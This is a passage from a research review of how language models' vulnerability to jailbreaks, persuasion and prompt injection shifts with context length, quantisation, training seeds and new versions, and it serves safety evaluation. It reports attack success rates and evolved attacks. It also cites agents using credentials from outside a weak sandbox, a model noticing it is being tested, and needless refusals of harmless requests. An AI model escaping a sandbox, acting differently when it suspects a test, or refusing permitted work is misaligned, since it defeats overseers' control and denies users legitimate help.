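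The study cannot separate the effect of language from that of country, because each country in it has one language and its own attacks. It also kept only attacks that had worked on at least one of three older OpenAI and Google models, which may make newer models from those companies look worse. A low attack success rate (ASR) can also mean that a model was unable to follow the request. CroissantLLM, a small French model, had an ASR of 8.0%, but 62.9% of its answers were irrelevant or incoherent.

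### Long contexts

Most safety tests use short prompts, while agents may work through hundreds of pages. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 100 harmful requests, alone or inside texts of 16,000 or 64,000 tokens. One version contained the full request, and the others split it into pieces that the model had to combine.

With no surrounding text, all 15 models responded safely to every request that appeared in full. At 64,000 tokens, 14 still did so at least 91% of the time, but Gemini-3-flash did so only 55% of the time. The perfect scores on the short test could not have revealed this difference.

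The order changed more when models had to combine two pieces.

| Safe responses (%) | No surrounding text | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120b | 91 | 44 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87 | 82 |
| Claude-sonnet-4.5 | 84 | 58 |
| Claude-haiku-4.5 | 81 | 79 |
| Qwen3-next-80b-thinking | 57 | 69 |
| Gemini-3-pro | 48 | 16 |

Long contexts lowered average safety from 60% to 45% and reversed the order of 27 of the 105 pairs among the 15 models (26%), fewer than the change of injection surface did. Each figure has a sampling error of about five points, so some of the reversals between models with similar scores are probably chance. A response also counts as safe if the model fails to put the pieces together, but the researchers found that models usually could combine harmless pieces, so such failures are unlikely to explain most of the differences.

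The same change in setting can move agents' refusal rates in opposite directions. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) added up to 200,000 tokens of random text to harmful tasks from AgentHarm for most of their four models. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to 40%, while GPT-5's stayed high. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80%, but the paper is inconsistent about how far. The abstract reports a fall to about 10%, which would put it below GPT-4.1-nano, while the main text says the rate halved, which would leave the two about level.

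GPT-4.1-nano refused more often, but its score on harmless tasks also fell from 80% to 40%, so the extra refusals did not necessarily make it safer in a useful way. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals.

### Compression

Quantisation shrinks a model by storing its weights with fewer bits, such as four instead of 16. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared six open models of up to about 7 billion parameters in several compressed formats. In the GGUF formats, compression down to about four bits changed refusal rates by less than three points for every model. Two other four-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ, did far more damage, though how much depended on the model.

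| Change in refusal rate (points) | AWQ | GPTQ |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −61.8 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −22.7 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | −15.9 | −12.3 |

Each model's losses were similar under AWQ and GPTQ, so they seem to depend more on the model than on which of the two methods is used. The losses differ enough between models that they could easily reverse a ranking made before compression. Refusal fell by at least 12 points in 11 of the AWQ and GPTQ versions. In seven of those, standard measures of answer quality stayed within two points of the original or improved, so checking quality alone would often miss the loss. For Llama 3.2 1B, one quality score rose by eight points. Compression should not improve a model, so something besides lost precision, such as prompt formatting, may also have changed.

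When a model seems to become less safe, part of the change can be a loss of coherence. Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) tested two sizes of Qwen3 in *Jagged Robustness*. Converting the 1.7-billion-parameter model to a four-bit format raised its compliance with harmful requests from 57% to 78%, but it also raised the share of repetitive and incoherent answers from 3% to 42%. The 4-billion-parameter model's compliance rose only from 15% to 19%, which could be due to chance, and it remained the safer of the two.

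Compression can also bring out social bias. In *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026), three models gave stereotyped answers at three bits to between 6% and 21% of the questions that had shown no bias at full precision. Findings on safety more broadly are mixed. According to the review of earlier work in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), some studies found that moderate compression made models harder to jailbreak, and larger models behaved more consistently across methods than small ones. The large losses in Kadadekar's study may therefore not apply to the much bigger models that companies run on their own servers.

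### Fine-tuning and system prompts

Companies often fine-tune a model on their own data, and this too can affect models unequally. *Q-realign* (2026), which proposes a way to restore safety while compressing a fine-tuned model, reports that fine-tuning harmed the safety of several other mainstream models more than that of LLaMA2-7B-Chat. Reordering is clearer in the two forgetting methods that Che and colleagues compared, which swapped ranks under tampering attacks, including fine-tuning. Because the original ranking may not hold, a company that plans to fine-tune a model should compare the candidates again afterwards.

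System prompts can greatly change how robust a model is, as Helm and colleagues found with Gemma 3 4B. When a buyer compares published ASRs for two models, the difference may therefore come from their system prompts. The experiment used only one model, so it cannot show whether a prompt that protects Gemma would protect other models equally well or change how they rank. Finding out would require testing several models with the same set of prompts.

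## Whether a profile survives retraining and new versions

Developers often replace their models, so a buyer who has tested one version needs to know how much of the result applies to the next. That depends on what produced the profile. If it came from the training data and methods, a successor built the same way should have similar weak points. But chance events in a single training run may also have produced it, and then retraining may change the weak points even when the data and methods stay the same.

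### 150 models with the same safety training

The most direct test is *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, October 2026). It starts from DataDecide, a public collection of one-billion-parameter models that covers 25 data recipes, each a body of text with its own sources, filtering and mixing. For each recipe, the paper uses three pretraining runs that differ only in their seed, a number that fixes the model's random starting weights and the order of the data.

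Chang and colleagues gave each of these 75 models the same safety training with two post-training seeds, which changed only the order of the examples. This produced 150 models. They sent each one 3,212 jailbreak prompts, collected 20 responses to each prompt, and recorded the share that were not refusals. A model's profile is its list of these shares, one per prompt. They then computed the Pearson correlation between every pair of profiles, corrected for the noise in measuring each share from 20 responses.

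| Kind of pair | Same data recipe | Same pretraining run | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twins | Yes | Yes | 0.984 |
| Same-recipe pair | Yes | No | 0.811 |
| Cross-recipe pair | No | No | 0.779 |

Twins, which differ only in their post-training seed, fail on almost the same prompts. Changing the pretraining run lowers the correlation between paired models by 0.173, and changing the data recipe as well lowers it by only another 0.032. The three kinds of pair ranked in the same order in all 25 recipes.

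The same-recipe correlation of 0.811 is still high. Squared, it means that one model's profile accounts for about 66% of the variation in its partner's, compared with 97% for twins and 61% for cross-recipe pairs. Much of this agreement comes from some prompts being easy for every model to refuse and others being hard. To remove part of it, Chang and colleagues used 1,212 prompts that combine 300 harmful requests with 91 attack templates. For each model, they subtracted the average effect of each template and each request, which left only the effect of particular combinations. The gap in correlation between twins and same-recipe pairs grew from 0.210 to 0.525. Since twins cannot correlate much above 1, same-recipe pairs can correlate at no more than about 0.5 on what remains.

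The data recipe matters much more for a profile's level than for its pattern. It explained 49% of the variation in how often models failed overall, while the pretraining run explained 32% and the post-training seed 19%. These shares are imprecise, with an interval of 12% to 70% for the data recipe. But a developer who changes the pretraining data could well make a model safer on average without being able to predict which prompts will still make it fail.

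### What one model reveals about another

As a group, the prompts that work best on one model work nearly as often on its partners. Chang and colleagues took the top 10% of prompts from one model and found that they worked 99% as often on a twin, 93% as often on a same-recipe partner and 92% as often on a cross-recipe partner.

The ranking of attacks carries over less well. The most effective of the 91 templates on one model was also the most effective on the other in 67% of twin pairs but only 27% of same-recipe pairs, compared with about 1% by chance. Each template has only 5 to 24 prompts, so the top template can easily change. Comparing any two templates is a steadier measure. When one template led another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, the order reversed 2.2% of the time on a twin and 25.3% of the time on a same-recipe partner. Even leads above 20 points reversed in 8.9%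 of same-recipe comparisons.

Profiles differ consistently enough between runs to identify which run a model came from. Chang and colleagues took one model from each of the 75 pretraining runs as a reference, then matched each remaining twin to the reference with the most similar profile. All 75 matches were right. With 50 randomly chosen prompts, 98% were right on average. A customer might use this method to notice that a provider had swapped the model behind an interface. Identifying the data recipe of an unfamiliar run was much harder. Even with nearly all the prompts, the researchers got 24 of 50 matches right.

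### Seeds, safety data and judges

To check whether the seed determines the profile, Chang and colleagues also pretrained one of the models twice more from its original seed, with the same starting weights and data order. Models from these repeated runs correlated at 0.844 on average, much closer to the 0.814 for different seeds of that recipe than to the 0.985 for twins. Sharing only the starting weights or only the data order made no detectable difference. Repeated runs can diverge because graphics processors do not always carry out calculations in the same order, and the tiny numerical differences that result can grow during training. In a separate check, the weights of runs with identical settings already differed after the first step. A developer who keeps the seed and the data therefore cannot count on getting the same profile back.

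The result held when the researchers replaced the safety data for one recipe's models with examples from other public sources. The gap between twins and same-recipe pairs was 0.178, compared with 0.175 before. Smaller models from that recipe had slightly larger gaps.

| Parameters | Twins | Same-recipe pairs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.988 | 0.784 | 0.204 |
| 300 million | 0.981 | 0.770 | 0.211 |
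| 1 billion | 0.985 | 0.814 | 0.171 |

The judge is a more serious concern, because it often mistook refusals for compliance. In an audit of responses from the 150 models, it labelled 55% as non-refusals, while humans labelled 30% that way. Twins write similar answers, so the judge could make the same mistakes on both and inflate their correlation. Two authors therefore labelled 1,200 responses from four models without knowing which model wrote them. With their labels and no correction for noise, twins correlated at 0.635 and same-recipe pairs at 0.479, a gap of 0.156 (interval 0.036 to 0.294). With the judge's labels on the same responses, the gap was 0.203, so the judge may exaggerate the effect but probably does not create it.

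Nobody has run this experiment on larger models. Chang and colleagues note that in an earlier project, each pretraining run of a 7-billion-parameter model took about 15,000 GPU-hours. Commercial models are far larger and go through much more safety training, including reinforcement learning, which the 150 models did not have. That extra training might make runs more alike or give them more chances to diverge.

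### Failures that come from post-training data

In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) find a cause that developers can control, which is accidental patterns in the post-training data. Developers assemble this data from separate datasets, each meant to teach some behaviour, and a model can learn the accidental patterns as well. If a coding dataset's examples use unusually formal language, for instance, the model may learn to answer formal questions with code.

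Their search program, SURF, looks for ordinary requests that trigger a chosen kind of failure. It writes requests with various features, has a judge score the responses, and then favours the features that led to the worst ones. SURF selected 75 final requests for each model and behaviour, and the table shows the share that caused a failure. "Analysis" means concentrating on a task while ignoring things such as the user's distress, and "rebuttal" means wrongly contradicting the user.

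| Model | Needless refusal | Rebuttal | Analysis | Needless code | Needless maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 52 | 12 | 28 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 39 | 91 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 9 | 39 | 32 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 100 | 23 | 63 | 0 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 | 13 | 12 | 88 | 12 | 8 |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 100 | 13 | 60 | 4 | 24 |
| Tülu 3 | 97 | 85 | 100 | 47 | 13 |

SURF selected these harmless requests for causing failures, so a figure of 100% does not mean that a model refuses every harmless request. A low figure may also mean that the search went badly. But when the researchers reworded the selected requests and sampled the models many times, the failures usually recurred in tens of percent of responses. The three Claude models belong to one generation, but needless refusals were easy to find in two of them and almost absent from the third.

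Murray and colleagues traced failures to training data only for Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published the data. A second program finds training responses that resemble a faulty answer and counts the features their prompts share. It linked unwanted code in answers to elaborate vocabulary in prompts. The word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses came from one coding dataset. The six commercial models fail in similar ways, but their training data are secret, so the cause can only be inferred.

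Retraining gave stronger evidence by showing that training data caused one of Tülu 3's failures. About 250 examples had taught the model to reject false claims about inventions, such as the claim that James Watt invented the airplane. The model then also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. These false denials became less common when researchers trained models with fewer of the examples or added correctly answered questions about real inventors. However, the retraining did not include the full reinforcement-learning stage.

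### How both results can hold

Murray and colleagues changed the post-training data, while Chang and colleagues kept those data the same within each comparison and changed the pretraining run. Chang's 150 models were trained on a version of the Tülu 3 data, including CoCoNot, which contains the invention examples. Any habit learned from these data would tend to appear in all 150 models and raise the correlation for every kind of pair, which may be one reason why even cross-recipe pairs correlate at 0.779.

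For example, post-training data with too few refusals of fictional requests might leave every model trained on it vulnerable to harmful requests framed as fiction. One run might then fail on a story about a chemist and another on a story about a spy. The developer could reduce the general weakness by adding more refusals, but could not tell from one run which stories would get past the next. The ranking of whole attack templates also changed between runs, so general weaknesses are not fully separate from weaknesses to individual prompts. Training the same base models on two different sets of safety data and correlating the results would show how much of a profile depends on those data.

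Pretraining can also affect safety in ways that a test halfway through training does not reveal. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a partly trained one-billion-parameter model and finished pretraining each on different text. After identical instruction training, the copies refused harmful requests at nearly the same rate. The researchers then trained all the copies to produce answers that raters preferred. The refusal rate fell by 32.2 points in the copy whose pretraining ended with ordinary web text, and by 24.0 points in the one whose pretraining ended with safety discussions.

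The safety text helped only if it came last, and the benefit almost vanished when the text amounted to only a few hundredths of a percent of the earlier training. Such text may therefore matter little for models with very long pretraining. But two versions of a model that look equally safe before a developer's last round of training may differ in safety afterward.

### Successive commercial versions

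Newer versions are usually harder to jailbreak. *JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 jailbreak methods on eight GPT and four Llama models and found that attack success rates generally fell with each release, most clearly within a model family. *aiXamine* (2026) breaks down the improvement by attack, using scores from 0 to 100, where higher is safer.

| Model | PAIR (repeated refinement) | Direct jailbreaks | Ciphers |
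|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 41 | 99 | 72 |
| Claude 4.5 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 84 | 65 |
| GPT-5 | 75 | 99 | 97 |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 68 | 74 |
| Grok 4 | 23 | 97 | 100 |
| Grok 4.1 | 38 | 99 | 97 |

PAIR is the strongest attack on every model in the table, so this part of the pattern persists across versions. But PAIR is also the strongest attack on most other companies' models, so this is little evidence that models inherit their profiles from earlier versions in the same family. Claude 3.5's weakness to ciphers was more specific to that model, and it disappeared in Claude 4.5.

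*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* tested Anthropic's 2026 models against search and persuasion attacks. Fable 5 resisted both better than Opus 4.8, but Fable 5.1 was less resistant to both than either older model, and the drop was larger against persuasion. Franco also calculated the attack success rates without the attempts that got an empty response.

| Percent | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
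|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that got a response | 91.0 | 56.1 | 76.4 |
| Search succeeded, if the model responded | 10.1 | 9.7 | 12.1 |
| Persuasion succeeded, if the model responded | 3.1 | 0.7 | 9.5 |

Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 under search came mostly from not responding, but its advantage under persuasion remained when non-responses were excluded. This comparison is imperfect because the models responded to different sets of requests. Fable 5.1, the newest model, resisted some attacks better than Fable 5 and others worse. The success rate of search on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% to 5.5%, while that of persuasion on requests about crime and fraud rose from 0.5% to 15.7%.

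Franco argues that the newer attacking model cannot explain all of this, because a stronger attacker should have raised the success rates of both kinds of attack about equally and would not have made child-safety attacks less successful. The drop in child-safety attack success is convincing evidence that the tested model changed. The unequal increase is weaker evidence, because persuasion allows only one attempt and may depend more on how well the attacker writes. Repeating the Fable 5 test with the newer attacker would show how much of the increase comes from the tested model.

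On a prompt-injection benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8, 2.8% against Fable 5 and 2.0% against Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. Anthropic then described Mythos 5.1, which shares a system card with Fable 5.1, as its most robust model yet on an external prompt-injection benchmark. So this release seems to have become less vulnerable to injected instructions even though it became more vulnerable to persuasion. Changes in the mid-sized Sonnet line were also uneven. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 resisted prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6 but performed about equally well in multi-turn safety tests.

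Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) covers the newest version, released in November. In more than 1,800 scenarios with a deliberately weak sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain an agent, Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside it in 39% of cases, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 also suspected more often that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The test involved no attacker, so it does not show whether the weakness to persuasion remains.

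Results for other companies' models are also uneven. In *INFUSE* (2026), prompt injection succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5 and 12.6% against the later GPT-5.4, but only 8.4% against the small GPT-5-Nano. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) studied the gap between how often models write working code and how often that code is also secure. For Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot, this gap widened in the middle versions before it narrowed, so comparing only the first and latest versions would have missed the widening.

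### Old attacks on new generations

*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) tested whether attacks found on one generation of Google's open Gemma models work on another. It used an automated search to evolve jailbreaks against four generations, with models from 7 billion to 31 billion parameters. The table shows the overall success rate and the rates for three of the seven harm categories.

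| ASR (%) | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 21.3 | 19.0 | 33.7 | 12.3 |
| Cybercrime | 70.4 | 47.2 | 83.3 | 1.9 |
| Misinformation | 7.4 | 16.7 | 79.6 | 52.8 |
| Harassment | 5.6 | 0.0 | 2.8 | 1.9 |

Gemma 3 was the least safe version overall, and also when Mitra sent the harmful requests without evolving them. Changes between versions differed by category. The cybercrime weakness nearly disappeared in Gemma 4, but that version was still much weaker on misinformation than Gemma 1 or 2. Each figure averages only three searches, too few for a conventional significance test, and results in some categories varied greatly between searches.

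Attacks evolved against one generation produced harmful answers from another only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time. Part of the drop may come from the judge's mistakes. The search keeps any attack the judge scores highly, even when the score is wrong, and a larger model confirmed only 74% of a sample of answers the judge had labeled harmful. The same mistakes might not recur when another model answers. Even so, a developer who only replays old attacks on a new version could easily conclude that it is safer when a fresh search would find new weaknesses.

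### Testing one checkpoint and its successor

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a trained model. Test results for a checkpoint apply to a buyer who will use that exact copy, as long as the provider does not change it. This is true whether or not another training run would have produced the same weak points.

One checkpoint is much weaker evidence about a training method. When Chang and colleagues compared two data recipes using one model from each, the recipe that was less safe on average across all six of its models looked safer in 23.4% of comparisons. Testing three pretraining runs of a recipe instead of one cut the typical error in its average failure rate from 3.4 points to 2.0. Researchers who claim, for example, that a dataset makes models resist role-play should therefore test several runs where they can.

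Some effects of a developer's approach do seem to carry over to new versions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which reports on a large public competition, found that robustness depended more on a model's family and training recipe than on its capability. A developer's record can therefore help predict how often its next model will fail, but it is a poor guide to which attacks will work.

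A buyer can also ask whether a new version comes from a new pretraining run. If it does, the results for small models suggest that many individual weak points will move. If the developer only continued training the old model, more of the profile may survive, but the results for the twins don't prove this. The twins differed only in the order of their post-training examples, and a real update usually changes the examples too. In either case, the buyer should test the new version with every attack type again, replaying old attacks and searching for new ones.
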